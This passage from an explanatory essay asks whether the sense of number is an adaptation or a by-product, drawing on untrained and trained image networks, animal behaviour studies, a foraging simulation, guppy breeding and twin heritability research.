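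The responses can't both be straight lines, because their sum would be another straight line with no peak. At least one of them has to bend. Suppose that for n dots an increasing unit responds with √n, which rises ever more slowly, and a decreasing unit responds with 30 − n. A unit in the next layer that gives the increasing unit a weight of w and the decreasing unit a weight of 1 receives

w√n + 30 − n

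which is largest at n = w²/4. Two different weights give two different preferred numbers:

| Number of dots | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Decreasing unit | 29 | 26 | 21 | 14 | 5 |
| Sum with w = 4 | 33 | 34 | 33 | 30 | 25 |
| Sum with w = 6 | 35 | 38 | 39 | 38 | 35 |

The unit with a weight of 4 responds most strongly to four dots, and the one with a weight of 6 to nine. If the weight is below 2, the response keeps falling as the number of dots increases from 1 to 30, and if it is above about 11, the response keeps rising. Random weights should therefore produce many units that respond most strongly to the smallest or largest number shown. Nasr and Nieder found this pattern in their untrained network, while the units in the trained network were spread more evenly across the numbers they responded to most.

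The same reasoning makes units tuned to zero less surprising. Any unit whose response falls steadily as the number of dots increases will respond most to an empty picture. Zero-tuned units made up 32.6% of the number-selective units before training and 20% afterwards. Nasr and Nieder trained classifiers to judge number from the trained network's number-selective units, and silencing the zero-tuned ones specifically impaired judgements of zero. This shows that a classifier trained on number can use these units. It doesn't show whether the network uses them to recognise objects, because the effect of silencing them on object recognition wasn't measured.

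### Divisive normalization

The units in these networks still mix number with the dots' appearance. Park and Huber (2022), in *A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization*, built a model with a single layer and no training whose total response depends almost entirely on number. Its filters respond to a bright spot on a darker surround and come in six sizes. The model then divides each unit's response by the combined response of its neighbours, an operation that neuroscientists have found throughout the cortex:

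R_i = D_i^γ / (c + Σ_j η_ij D_j^γ)

D_i is the filter's output, with negative values set to zero. The weight η_ij shrinks with the distance between units i and j, c prevents division by zero, and γ controls how strongly the largest responses dominate.

The filters nearly cancel the effect of spacing before any division takes place, because small filters respond more when the dots are far apart and large filters respond more when the dots are close together. But the summed output of the filters still depends as much on the size of the dots as on their number.

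Division removes most of the effect of size. In a simplified version where each dot has its own neighbourhood and γ and c are 1, a dot that drives its filters with total strength S contributes S/(1 + S). A small dot with a drive of 10 contributes 0.91, and a large dot with a drive of 40 contributes 0.98. Four small dots also have a total drive of 40, but they contribute 3.64 because each is divided separately. In the full model, the effect of number relative to the baseline response was 0.577, compared with 0.065 for size and 0.032 for spacing.

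Dots that are close together share a neighbourhood and weaken each other's responses. The model's response was therefore 3.0% lower when dots were grouped in pairs and 6.0% lower when they were spaced irregularly. People also underestimate the number of dots in such displays. Without the division, the model showed no such errors, or errors in the opposite direction. This supports Park and Huber's view that early vision produces both the number sense and its illusions. However, for very small, densely packed dots, the model became less sensitive to number and moderately sensitive to size and spacing.

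Zhou, Chen and Wang (2022), in *Role of Lateral Inhibition on Visual Number Sense*, also obtained number-selective responses from random weights when units inhibited their neighbours. But people still design untrained networks. Park and Huber chose the filters and their sizes, and engineers developed convolutional networks to recognise objects. If those choices produce number-selective units, the units are by-products of an architecture that people selected for another purpose.

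Whether an untrained network shows a number sense depends on its architecture. Cho and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the activations of 12 kinds of network to judge which of two pictures had more dots. With random weights, accuracy was 97.4% for DenseNet121 and 96.8% for the transformer ViT-B/16, but 64.6% for Vim-S and 58.9% for EfficientNet-B0. After training on photographs, all 12 scored above 95%. Most of these figures come from a single network of each kind, but the differences between untrained networks are large.

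### A number line from putting and taking

Representing number does not obviously help a network recognise objects. In *A number sense as an emergent property of the manipulating brain*, Kondapaneni and Perona (2024) used a task where it would help. They imagined a child who can put a small toy into a bowl, take one out, or shake the bowl. The network learned to identify the action from pictures of the scene before and after, without being told how many objects the pictures showed.

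The training pictures contained up to three squares, which moved at random between pictures. In the harder version, the squares also varied in size and contrast, so total brightness was a poor guide to number. The network reduced each picture to two coordinates, and a classifier compared the coordinates of the two pictures. On new pictures with up to three squares, the classifier identified the action with an error below 1%.

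Kondapaneni and Perona then looked at the coordinates of pictures with up to 30 squares, the most they tested. The pictures lay along a line, almost perfectly in order of number. They formed a separate cluster for each number up to about six, while larger numbers overlapped. With the distance from zero to one as the unit, positions on the line gave estimates within 10% to 15% of the true number. The line appeared in all 30 training runs, and in versions with up to 256 coordinates instead of two.

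An earlier version of the study, Kondapaneni and Perona's 2021 preprint, called action prediction an "unrelated task" and said that the network needed no teacher. The published version more accurately calls the task supervised pre-training. A put always adds an object and a take always removes one, so the label for each action also indicates which picture contains more. For up to three objects, training very probably selected the numerical order because it distinguishes puts from takes. Arranging the pictures along a line also makes the actions simple to classify, since a put moves forward, a take moves back and a shake stays in place.

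The rest of the line needs another explanation, because no training picture contained more than three squares and so nothing rewarded the network for placing 20 before 21. The order of larger numbers is a by-product of how the network measures small ones. This order didn't help with the original task, since the classifier made more and more errors beyond three objects. Part of the line's range may also come from the network's first three layers, which Kondapaneni and Perona took from an AlexNet trained on photographs and kept fixed.

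### What does training on photographs add?

An earlier experiment suggested that training refines a rough sense of number. Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Perception of visual numerosity in humans and machines*, trained 144 networks to model unlabeled pictures of dots, much as Stoianov and Zorzi had done. They then trained classifiers on the networks' activations to choose the picture with more dots. After one pass through the training pictures, the choices followed the dots' total perimeter more closely than their number, but after 200 passes they followed number more closely.

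The networks' Weber fraction also fell from 0.32 to 0.22, so they could distinguish numbers with ratios closer to 1. But photographs make a better test, because all the training pictures showed dots, and representing number could have helped the networks model them.

Cho and colleagues compared AlexNet before and after training on photographs, and training seemed to make almost no difference. A classifier that read 256 number-selective units picked the picture with more dots 84.5% of the time before training and 85.4% after.

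They then used pictures of black and white dots, varying both the number of dots and the proportion that were white. A picture with two white dots out of three has a higher proportion of white dots than one with five out of ten, but fewer white dots. Young children often get such problems wrong and improve with age. When proportion and number conflicted like this, a classifier judging proportion scored 49.9% on the untrained network, no better than guessing, and 60.6% on the trained one.

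These two scores are for judging proportion. Cho and colleagues also tested judgements of number, using pairs that differed by a single dot:

| Judgement | Other cue | Cues agree: untrained | Cues agree: trained | Cues conflict: untrained | Cues conflict: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher proportion of white | Number of white dots | 76.9% | 78.9% | 49.9% | 60.6% |
| Higher proportion of white | Total number of dots | 60.0% | 67.5% | 51.6% | 61.2% |
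| More dots | Proportion of white | 57.4% | 71.3% | 58.4% | 68.1% |

In the last row, the untrained network's judgements of number were no worse when proportion pointed the other way. Training improved them by about 14 points when the cues agreed and 10 points when they conflicted, so it made number easier to read in general, rather than mainly when the cues conflicted. The earlier scores of 84.5% and 85.4% probably hid this improvement because most of those comparisons were easier. Training reduced interference mainly in judgements of proportion, where the gap between agreeing and conflicting cues shrank from 27 points to 18 when the other cue was the number of white dots.

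### Angle and overlap

Cho and colleagues explain these results by the geometry of the activations. To find the directions that represent number, they averaged the responses to all pictures with the same number of dots and looked for the directions in which these averages varied most. They did the same for proportion. In AlexNet, this gave a line for number and a plane for proportion. The angle θ between them is given by

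cos θ = σ_max(V_Nᵀ V_P)

where the columns of V_N and V_P are perpendicular directions of length one spanning the line and the plane, and σ_max is the largest singular value of their product. At 0° the line lies within the plane, and at 90° it is perpendicular to it.

Training increased this angle, θ, from 5.8° to 31.6°. A classifier that has to ignore every change within the proportion plane can use only the component of the number line perpendicular to the plane, which is sin θ of the line's length. Training therefore raised the usable fraction from 10% to 52%.

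They also fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the responses for each combination of number and proportion, then calculated how much each pair of distributions overlapped, from 0 for none to 1 for identical distributions. The average overlap fell from 0.282 to 0.083. The angle increased and the overlap decreased in all 12 kinds of network, although in one of them the angle rose only from 18.1° to 18.8°.

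To test whether this geometry affects what a classifier can read, Cho and colleagues edited the activations of trained networks. In one experiment they bent the activations to change the angle by up to 15° either way while keeping the overlap almost constant. In another they changed the overlap and kept the angle fixed:

x′ = x + (a − 1)QQᵀ(x − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average activation for a given combination of number and proportion, and QQᵀ picks out the part of an activation along the number and proportion directions. In those directions, setting a = 0.25 moves each activation three-quarters of the way towards its average, and setting a = 4 moves it to four times its original distance from that average.

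After each edit, they trained new classifiers to read number and proportion. More overlap made these classifiers less accurate, but changing the angle had little effect. They then deleted the directions for one quantity and measured how much accuracy a classifier for the other lost without retraining. A larger angle reduced this loss, and more overlap increased it. Classifiers can therefore read number equally accurately from two networks even if their readings depend much more on proportion in one network than in the other.

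Part of this outcome follows from the mathematics. When the number line is at a larger angle to the proportion plane, deleting the plane leaves more of the line intact. The edit that reduces overlap moves each response towards the average for the correct combination, so it uses the answers the classifier has to find. The experiments confirm that angle and overlap measure something useful to a classifier trained on number and proportion. They don't test whether either property helps the network recognise objects, which is what it was trained to do.

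### Changing what the network learns from

Cho and colleagues then trained AlexNet on the same photographs with shuffled labels, as a control. This network received the same images but could lower its loss only by memorising arbitrary answers. They trained another version with correct labels, starting with blurred, low-contrast images and improving their quality during training, roughly as an infant's vision improves.

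They also used two kinds of self-supervised training, which needs no labels. RotNet learns to tell how far an image has been turned. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each image, by cropping and recolouring it, and learns to give them similar representations while keeping other images apart. Cho and colleagues applied SimCLR to photographs and to four kinds of synthetic image: random noise, striped gratings, patterns that share some statistics of natural images, and varied geometric patterns generated by small programs called shaders. The last two columns below give the scores for judging proportion when the number of white dots agreed or conflicted with it:

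| Training | Angle | Overlap | Cues agree | Cues conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8° | 0.282 | 76.9% | 49.9% |
| Photographs, correct labels | 31.6° | 0.083 | 78.9% | 60.6% |
| Photographs, shuffled labels | 1.8° | 0.565 | 54.6% | 59.3% |
| Photographs of improving quality | 51.9° | 0.084 | 78.9% | 59.8% |
| RotNet, photographs | 32.6° | 0.102 | 74.8% | 52.6% |
| SimCLR, photographs | 46.8° | 0.065 | 82.8% | 61.6% |
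| SimCLR, noise | 1.6° | 0.561 | 52.3% | 72.5% |
| SimCLR, gratings | 35.5° | 0.211 | 70.5% | 65.9% |
| SimCLR, statistical patterns | 39.9° | 0.062 | 84.4% | 65.9% |
| SimCLR, shaders | 58.3° | 0.052 | 82.9% | 59.6% |

Number and proportion became more separate with every kind of training except shuffled labels and noise, which made them less separate than in the untrained network. So to separate them further, the network needs regularities that it can learn from the images. Changing its weights or showing it photographs isn't enough. When Cho and colleagues shuffled only some of the labels, the separation grew as the share of correct labels rose.

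The scores for conflicting cues don't follow this pattern. The network trained on noise scored highest, at 72.5%, which Cho and colleagues can't explain. They note that its overall accuracy was only 56.4% and that classifiers trained to read number or proportion from it did no better than always giving the median answer. The network trained on shuffled labels scored 59.3%, almost as high as the normally trained one, despite its poor geometry. On its own, the rise from 49.9% to 60.6% is therefore weak evidence of a refined number sense. Distinguishing useful training from these two failures requires the angle, the overlap and the scores for agreeing cues.

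### Number or visual features in general?

Training on photographs makes number-selective units rarer, but we would expect them to become more common if representing number helped a network recognise objects. They did become more common in the network that Zhang and Wu trained to report the number of dots. After training on photographs, the remaining units respond more consistently and number is easier to separate from proportion, but better features of other kinds could cause both changes.

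The self-supervised results support the same conclusion. A large crop of a photograph may show five birds and a small crop only two, and SimCLR trains the network to represent the two crops alike. If anything, this should make the network less likely to represent number, but SimCLR produced a larger angle and less overlap than training with labels did. Training on gratings, which contain stripes but no scattered objects, also increased the angle.

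More likely, training selects features that separate many properties of an image, such as brightness, texture and shape. Adding dots to a picture adds edges, while raising the proportion of white dots makes the dots brighter on average. A network that learns to separate edges from brightness will therefore separate number from proportion to some extent, even if representing either quantity never lowered its loss. But brightness can't be the whole explanation, because the trained networks kept their advantage when Cho and colleagues varied the white area independently of the proportion of white dots.

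Number could still have helped the network label photographs, since a flock of birds and a single bird may need different labels. Researchers could remove this benefit by training a network only on photographs that show one object each. If number and proportion separated just as much, the benefit couldn't explain the refinement. Researchers could also measure the angles between other pairs of properties, such as the size and orientation of shapes. If training increased those angles by similar amounts, there would be little reason to treat number as special.

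## Is the number sense of animals an adaptation or a by-product?

Many animals, like some untrained image networks, have a rough sense of number. Biologists usually call it an adaptation in animals, meaning that those that could tell which patch held more food, or which rival group was larger, left more offspring. But if ordinary vision provides a sense of number anyway, the ability could be useful even if selection never favoured it for that reason.

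### Weber's law

Animals mostly estimate numbers instead of counting exactly. Whether they can tell two numbers apart depends on the ratio between them, a pattern that Weber's law describes:

ΔI/I = c

Under Weber's law, ΔI/I = c, where I is a number of objects, ΔI is the smallest increase that the animal can notice, and c is a constant called the Weber fraction. *Why do we differ in number sense?* (Tosto, Petrill and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a person who can only just tell five objects from seven. This person's Weber fraction is (7 − 5)/5 = 0.4, so they should be able to tell 10 from 14 but not 10 from 12. The fraction falls from about 1.0 in six-month-old babies to 0.11 in adults.

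Nieder (2020), in *The Adaptive Value of Numerical Competence*, describes an experiment in which frogs chose between two patches of food:

| Items in the two patches | Increase over the smaller number | Could the frogs tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 0.33 | No |
| 4 and 6 | 0.50 | No |
| 2 and 4 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 3 and 6 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 4 and 8 | 1.00 | Yes |

These results put the frogs' Weber fraction between 0.5 and 1. Weber's law fits some other animals less well. Mosquitofish can tell a shoal of three from a shoal of four, an increase of 0.33, but not four from seven, an increase of 0.75. Some researchers therefore propose a separate system that tracks up to about four objects individually. Nieder doubts this, partly because other studies of fish found that Weber's law held for both small and large numbers.

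Single neurons show a similar pattern. Monkeys and crows never trained on number have neurons that respond most to one particular number of objects, and this tuning is broader in neurons that prefer larger numbers. In *Exploring the Neural Substrates of Number Sense*, Zanon, Brennan and colleagues (2026) report number-selective neurons in zebrafish larvae only three days after fertilisation. The larvae saw between one and five dots, and responses to the smaller numbers developed first.

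The number sense therefore seems to need little experience. But an ability can be innate and still be a by-product, like the number-selective units in untrained image networks.

### Benefits in the wild

Nieder assumes that numerical ability, like any other trait, must bring a significant advantage to emerge and persist. Gould and Lewontin attacked a similar assumption. Most of his review, however, covers evidence that animals use number in situations that affect their survival and reproduction.

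In the best-known field study, from 1994, McComb and colleagues played lionesses recordings of either one unfamiliar lion roaring or three roaring in an overlapping chorus. The lionesses were less likely to approach when they heard three, and the ratio of adult defenders to intruders best predicted whether they approached. Lionesses that misjudged the odds could be injured or lose their territory. *The Social Relevance of Numbers* (2025) lists similar findings in spotted hyenas, chimpanzees, black howler monkeys and free-ranging dogs.

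American coots lay eggs in each other's nests. A host that rejects the foreign eggs typically still lays an average-sized clutch of her own. If she stopped laying when the nest looked full, the extra eggs should make her lay fewer, so she seems to keep track of only her own eggs. But her body might instead stop after the usual number without her needing to count anything.

Three lions also make more sound than one. In *Response to intruder number is related to spontaneous quantity discrimination performance*, Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues (2025) played recordings of one, two or three callers at natural volume to wild magpies in Western Australia, and the magpies responded more strongly to three callers than to one. In a sample of 21 recordings, the three-caller choruses averaged 85.9 decibels and the single callers 81.3. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but 4.6 decibels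 is nearly a threefold difference in sound power, about what three callers should produce. The magpies may have been responding to volume.

Blackburn and colleagues also let 21 magpies choose between two strands of cheese and three, four or five. The birds tended to take the larger amount. The researchers expected the birds that did best to respond most strongly to three callers, but these birds spent less time on the lookout afterwards than the others. They may have assessed the threat faster, or the two tests may not measure the same ability. If the tests measure different things, we can't add up the benefits of judging food, rivals and eggs as if one ability produced them all.

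The better evidence that wild animals use number itself comes from baboons. Models of how a troop chooses its direction worked best when each baboon in the model compared the approximate numbers of animals heading each way. According to Nieder, non-numerical cues couldn't explain these choices.

None of this shows that a finer number sense leads to more offspring. Selection in the Price equation requires that kind of covariance between a trait and fitness. Nieder concedes that the evidence from the wild is mainly suggestive, and that researchers describe the benefits intuitively, with almost no quantitative models. *Evidence for individual discrimination and numerical assessment in collective antipredator behaviour* (2019), a study of jackdaws, also notes that most research on number sense uses captive animals and that the value of this sense in nature is "widely assumed".

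Nieder also argues that Weber's law suits an animal's needs, because telling one food item from two matters more than telling 10 from 11. The first step doubles the amount of food, while the second increases it by only 10%. But the extra item contains the same energy in both cases, so the argument works only if each further item is worth less to the animal than the last, perhaps because the animal is nearly full. Weber's law also holds for quantities such as duration, so it may reflect how nervous systems represent magnitudes in general.

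His other general argument rests on how widespread the ability is. Cosmos' *I count therefore I am* quotes him as saying that different groups of animals "obviously developed this trait independently" and that this strongly indicates adaptive value. Zanon and colleagues regard it as an open question whether the ability evolved independently in these groups, although the differences between the brain areas that mammals, birds and fish use for number suggest that it did. If all these animals inherited the ability from one ancestor, its presence in many species is evidence of only one origin.

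Even if the number sense evolved independently many times, it could still be a by-product. Cho and colleagues could read number from image networks with quite different designs, none of them trained to judge number. If eyes and brains that separate objects from their background tend to produce a number sense, lineages will converge on it whenever they evolve good vision. Selection in each lineage could then have favoured vision rather than the number sense itself.

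### Number or amount?

Six apples usually have more surface area, a longer total outline and more weight than three. Leibovich and colleagues argued in *From "Sense of Number" to "Sense of Magnitude"* (2017) that people and animals may solve number tasks mainly by using such continuous magnitudes. On this view, the basic ability is a sense of amount, which experimenters have mistaken for a sense of number.

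*Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains* reports that bees learned a conventional number-discrimination task, but further controls revealed that they were relying on continuous quantities. Their behaviour could still have the usual signs of a number sense, so passing a number test and following Weber's law are not enough to show that an animal represents number.

Defenders of the number sense reply that other experiments have better controls. An animal that uses area as a substitute for number must also know whether area rises or falls with number in the task, and experimenters can vary that relationship from trial to trial. Nieder cites rhesus macaques that could match pictures by shape, colour, surface area or number. Whenever the numerical ratio was favourable, they matched by number. If they had only a general sense of magnitude, they should have had no reason to prefer number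 to area.

These replies make it likely that some animals represent number, but not that selection favoured them for doing so. Foraging may select a sense of number only through a correlated property, as Sober's toy selected black balls. An animal lives on the energy in its food, so choosing the patch with more items helps only when that patch also contains more energy. Some experiments that separated number from energy found that animals preferred larger items to more numerous ones. Foraging may therefore have selected for the ability to judge amount, with the sense of number as a by-product.

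Number matters more directly in some other situations. Each egg in a coot's nest, whatever its size, is a possible chick to feed. In a fight between groups, the number of fighters matters, but so do their size and strength. What selection favoured may therefore differ between species, and between uses within a species.

### Foragers that evolved in a computer

Selection for successful foraging can produce number discrimination, at least in a simulation. *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense* describes an artificial ecosystem that Hope, Stoianov and Zorzi built in 2010. The ecosystem was a grid of 100 by 100 cells, each holding between 0 and 9 units of food. Two hundred agents lived on the grid, each controlled by a small recurrent network. An agent could sense the food in its own cell and the three cells ahead, and could turn left or right, move forward, or eat.

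The networks didn't learn during their lives. The program repeatedly picked two agents at random and replaced the one that collected food more slowly with a child of both. The child's connections were a mix of its parents' connections, with a small random mutation. After several million rounds, the agents collected food efficiently.

Hope and colleagues then put each agent between two cells with different amounts of food, covering every pair of amounts from 1 to 9. Many agents chose the larger amount much more often than chance, and some were highly accurate. Like animals, they made more mistakes when the two amounts were close together and when both were large. Some units in the networks became steadily more active as the amount rose, and others became steadily less active.

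About 20% of the final agents still chose food at random. They could survive because collecting food quickly can make up for choosing it badly. So an animal can do well without a number sense even in a world where better foraging is an advantage.

The simulation shows that this kind of selection can produce number discrimination, but not that it produced the ability in animals. It also can't separate number from amount, because an agent perceived seven units of food as seven active inputs out of nine and never had to judge the number of objects that differed in size. A version in which large items contained more food than small ones would test whether foraging favours a sense of number or of total food.

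Zorzi and Testolin propose that genes specify the basic wiring of the visual system and general ways of learning, and that a number sense emerges from these, so they don't think evolution had to build it in. To support this, they gave a network fixed filters for detecting bright and dark spots, followed by a layer with random connections. A classifier trained on that layer's activations could compare numbers of objects, with a Weber fraction of about 0.35. After the network learned to model unlabelled pictures of objects, the fraction fell to 0.20.

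Learning also made the network less dependent on cues other than number. When one picture had twice as many objects as the other, the classifier's accuracy before learning was 99% if area, outline and object size pointed to the right answer, but 65% if they pointed to the wrong one. After learning, the figures were 97% and 96%. But, as in the later experiment by Testolin and colleagues, every training picture showed a set of objects.

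This makes it possible, but not certain, that the number sense is a by-product. Visual systems could have evolved to detect objects and produced a crude number sense as a side effect. Animals might then have used it to choose between shoals or rivals, and selection might have refined it or kept it from degrading. In that case the number sense would have begun as a by-product and become an exaptation, and its later refinements would be adaptations. To tell these histories apart, we need evidence about how the ability responds to selection.

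### Guppies bred for larger brains

A breeding experiment on guppies comes closest. *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies* describes the method. The researchers started with three populations of 75 pairs, let each pair reproduce, then weighed the parents' brains and compared the weights with those predicted from body size. They bred one line from the offspring of the quarter of pairs with the largest brains for their body size, and another from the offspring of the quarter with the smallest. After two generations, relative brain size differed between the lines by 9.0% in females and 7.7% in males.

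The researchers then trained females to find food beside a card with either two or four symbols, and tested which card they swam to when there was no food. Females from the large-brained lines did better (P = 0.006). Healy and Rowe suggested that small-brained fish might have learned less because they ate less during training. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) reply in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* that all the fish ate every day. They also tested untrained fish from the same lines and found no significant difference in preference for one number over the other (P = 0.192).

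The symbols varied in size to stop the fish from using area. During training, one card had four symbols of 0.25 cm² each and the other had two of 0.5 cm² each, so both had a total area of 1 cm². In the test, every symbol measured 0.375 cm². The fish therefore couldn't have succeeded by learning to prefer a particular total area or symbol size. But if the symbols had the same shape, the total outline length on the card with four was about 41% greater in training and twice as great in the test. A fish could have learned to choose by outline length, a cue that Testolin's image networks also used early in their training.

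The experiment selected for brain size, so even if the fish did use number, their better learning about it was a by-product. The same lines also differed in other ways. Large-brained guppies did better in mazes and when a previously rewarded choice stopped being rewarded, according to *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* (2020), although in that study brain size didn't predict how they learned over a series of such reversals. *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation* reports that brain size was linked to a bolder, more "proactive" personality. The number test used only one pair of numbers, two and four, so it measured how well guppies learned to use an easy difference, not how fine a difference they could see.

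The experiment shows that number learning can change within a few generations without any selection on numerical ability. The large-brained fish also had smaller guts and fewer offspring. If large brains persist in wild guppies despite these drawbacks, they presumably have some benefit, but it needn't be numerical.

A more direct experiment would breed guppies for number discrimination itself. Researchers could then release these lines into ponds with predators, where choosing the larger shoal protects a fish, and into ponds without predators. If the better discriminators left more offspring only in the ponds with predators, that would be good evidence of selection for the ability.

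### Twins and genes

Selection can change a trait only if offspring inherit some of the differences between their parents. Breeders express this as

R = h²S

where S is how far the average of the parents differs from the population's, R is the change in the next generation, and h² is the heritability, the share of the variation that is due to genetic differences. If the average Weber fraction is 0.28, the people who have children average 0.26, and h² is 0.32, the next generation should average about 0.274.

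These figures for the average and the heritability come from Tosto and colleagues, who tested 2,259 pairs of 16-year-old British twins. The twins saw yellow and blue dots for 0.4 seconds and judged whether there were more yellow or blue ones. Identical twins share all their genes and non-identical twins share about half of those that vary, so genetic influences make identical twins more alike than non-identical twins. In the best-fitting model, genes accounted for 32% of the variation in Weber fractions, and influences that twins in a family don't share, including measurement error, accounted for 68%.

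Tosto and colleagues suggest that this modest heritability may be a sign of past selection. Selection that consistently favours a better number sense removes harmful variants, leaving fewer genetic differences between people. Traits closely tied to survival and fertility do tend to be less heritable than traits such as height.

The heritability may not be low, though. When people took the test twice, their accuracy scores correlated at only 0.62, so much of the variation was probably noise. Dividing the 35% heritability of accuracy by 0.62 to allow for the noise gives roughly 56%, which would be no sign of past selection. Zanon and colleagues also describe a heritability of about 30% as consistent with findings for almost all other human behaviour and cognition. Such a typical figure can't show that selection acted on number in particular.

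A second estimate came from testing whether, among 1,118 unrelated people, those with slightly more similar DNA had more similar scores. The estimate was zero, with a standard error of 0.29, so the true value could easily be as high as 0.5. Such estimates are usually about half of those from twins, which would be 0.16 here, and a sample of this size couldn't distinguish that from zero.

Heritability also concerns differences between people, not why they have a number sense at all. Genes give people five fingers on each hand, yet most differences in how many fingers adults have are due to accidents. Low heritability is therefore equally compatible with a number sense that was selected for and one that is a by-product of selection on vision. Zanon and colleagues make a related point about indirect selection, in which a gene becomes more or less common because of its effect on a different trait.

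More recent work has looked for particular genes. Zanon and colleagues list more than a dozen candidates, mostly from studies of mathematical ability or of conditions that impair it. Nearly all affect how neurons grow and connect. Only one, *FZD9*, has experimental evidence of a role in number sense. People with Williams syndrome, who lack one copy of this gene and about 25 others, find it harder to judge how many objects there are.

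The evidence comes from zebrafish in which researchers disabled the fish's version of *FZD9* or of *BAZ1B*, another of the missing genes. They measured how long each fish spent near the larger of two shoals:

| Gene and number of working copies | 2 or 5 fish | 2 or 4 fish | 2 or 3 fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| *baz1b*, two | Preferred larger | No preference | No preference |
| *baz1b*, one | Preferred larger | No preference | No preference |
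| *baz1b*, none | No preference | No preference | No preference |
| *fzd9b*, two | Preferred larger | Preferred larger | No preference |
| *fzd9b*, one | No preference | No preference | Preferred larger |
| *fzd9b*, none | No preference | No preference | No preference |

Zanon and colleagues conclude that losing either gene impairs judgements of larger quantities. But fish with one working copy of *fzd9b* preferred the larger shoal only in what should be the hardest comparison, which suggests the results are noisy. The researchers didn't control for the total area or movement of the shoals. Disabling *baz1b* also changes social behaviour, and disabling *fzd9b* changes anxiety. Since fish join shoals for safety, a less anxious or less sociable fish might show no preference even if it can see which shoal is larger.

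So far, the genetic evidence points to genes with many effects on the developing brain. A variant that improved only number discrimination and had spread unusually fast would be much stronger evidence that the number sense is an adaptation.

### Arithmetic and older circuits

The number sense is distinct from arithmetic, whatever its origin. In *Is There Really an Evolved Capacity for Number?* (2017), the cognitive scientist Rafael Núñez objected to using the word "number" for both. He argued that evolution gave people and animals a sense of quantity, while exact number depends on language and other cultural practices. Nieder replied that human mathematics has its roots in the ability people share with animals.

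Evidence from the Mundurukú, an Amazonian people whose language has number words only up to five, gives some support to each side. According to Tosto and colleagues, the Mundurukú can approximate quantities well beyond five but have difficulty with exact calculation. Approximation therefore doesn't need number words, as Nieder would expect, but exact number seems to need something from culture, as Núñez would expect. Chimpanzees, parrots and crows have learned to connect symbols or words with quantities, but only after extensive training by people.

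Dehaene and Cohen argue in *Cultural Recycling of Cortical Maps* (2007) that writing and arithmetic are too recent for evolution to have produced brain circuits for them, so learners must reuse circuits that already do something similar. They call this neuronal recycling. In their account, reading takes over part of the visual system that recognises objects, and arithmetic takes over areas of the parietal lobe that represent quantity. The older circuits limit what people can easily learn and should leave traces in how they read and calculate.

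People are faster and more accurate at comparing the numerals 3 and 9 than 3 and 5, although the shapes of the digits have nothing to do with the sizes of the numbers. This looks like an effect of the approximate number sense. But language models also tend to represent nearby numerals similarly, so people might acquire the same pattern just from the contexts in which numerals occur.

Evidence that number sense and mathematical ability are connected is also mixed. Among the 16-year-old twins, number sense correlated with mathematics at 0.33, but it also correlated with non-verbal ability (0.27) and speed of processing (0.25). Zanon and colleagues cite experiments in which practice at judging quantities improved exact arithmetic. This is better evidence because the experimenters changed one ability and measured the other. However, a study of six- and seven-year-olds found that mathematical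 achievement was related to how they compared numerals but not to how they compared groups of objects.

Arithmetic lessons could in turn make people better at estimating quantities. Recycling allows for this, since a circuit that takes on a new function may change how it performs its old one. Each child has to adapt the quantity circuits to arithmetic by learning, whereas natural selection adapted feathers to flight over many generations.
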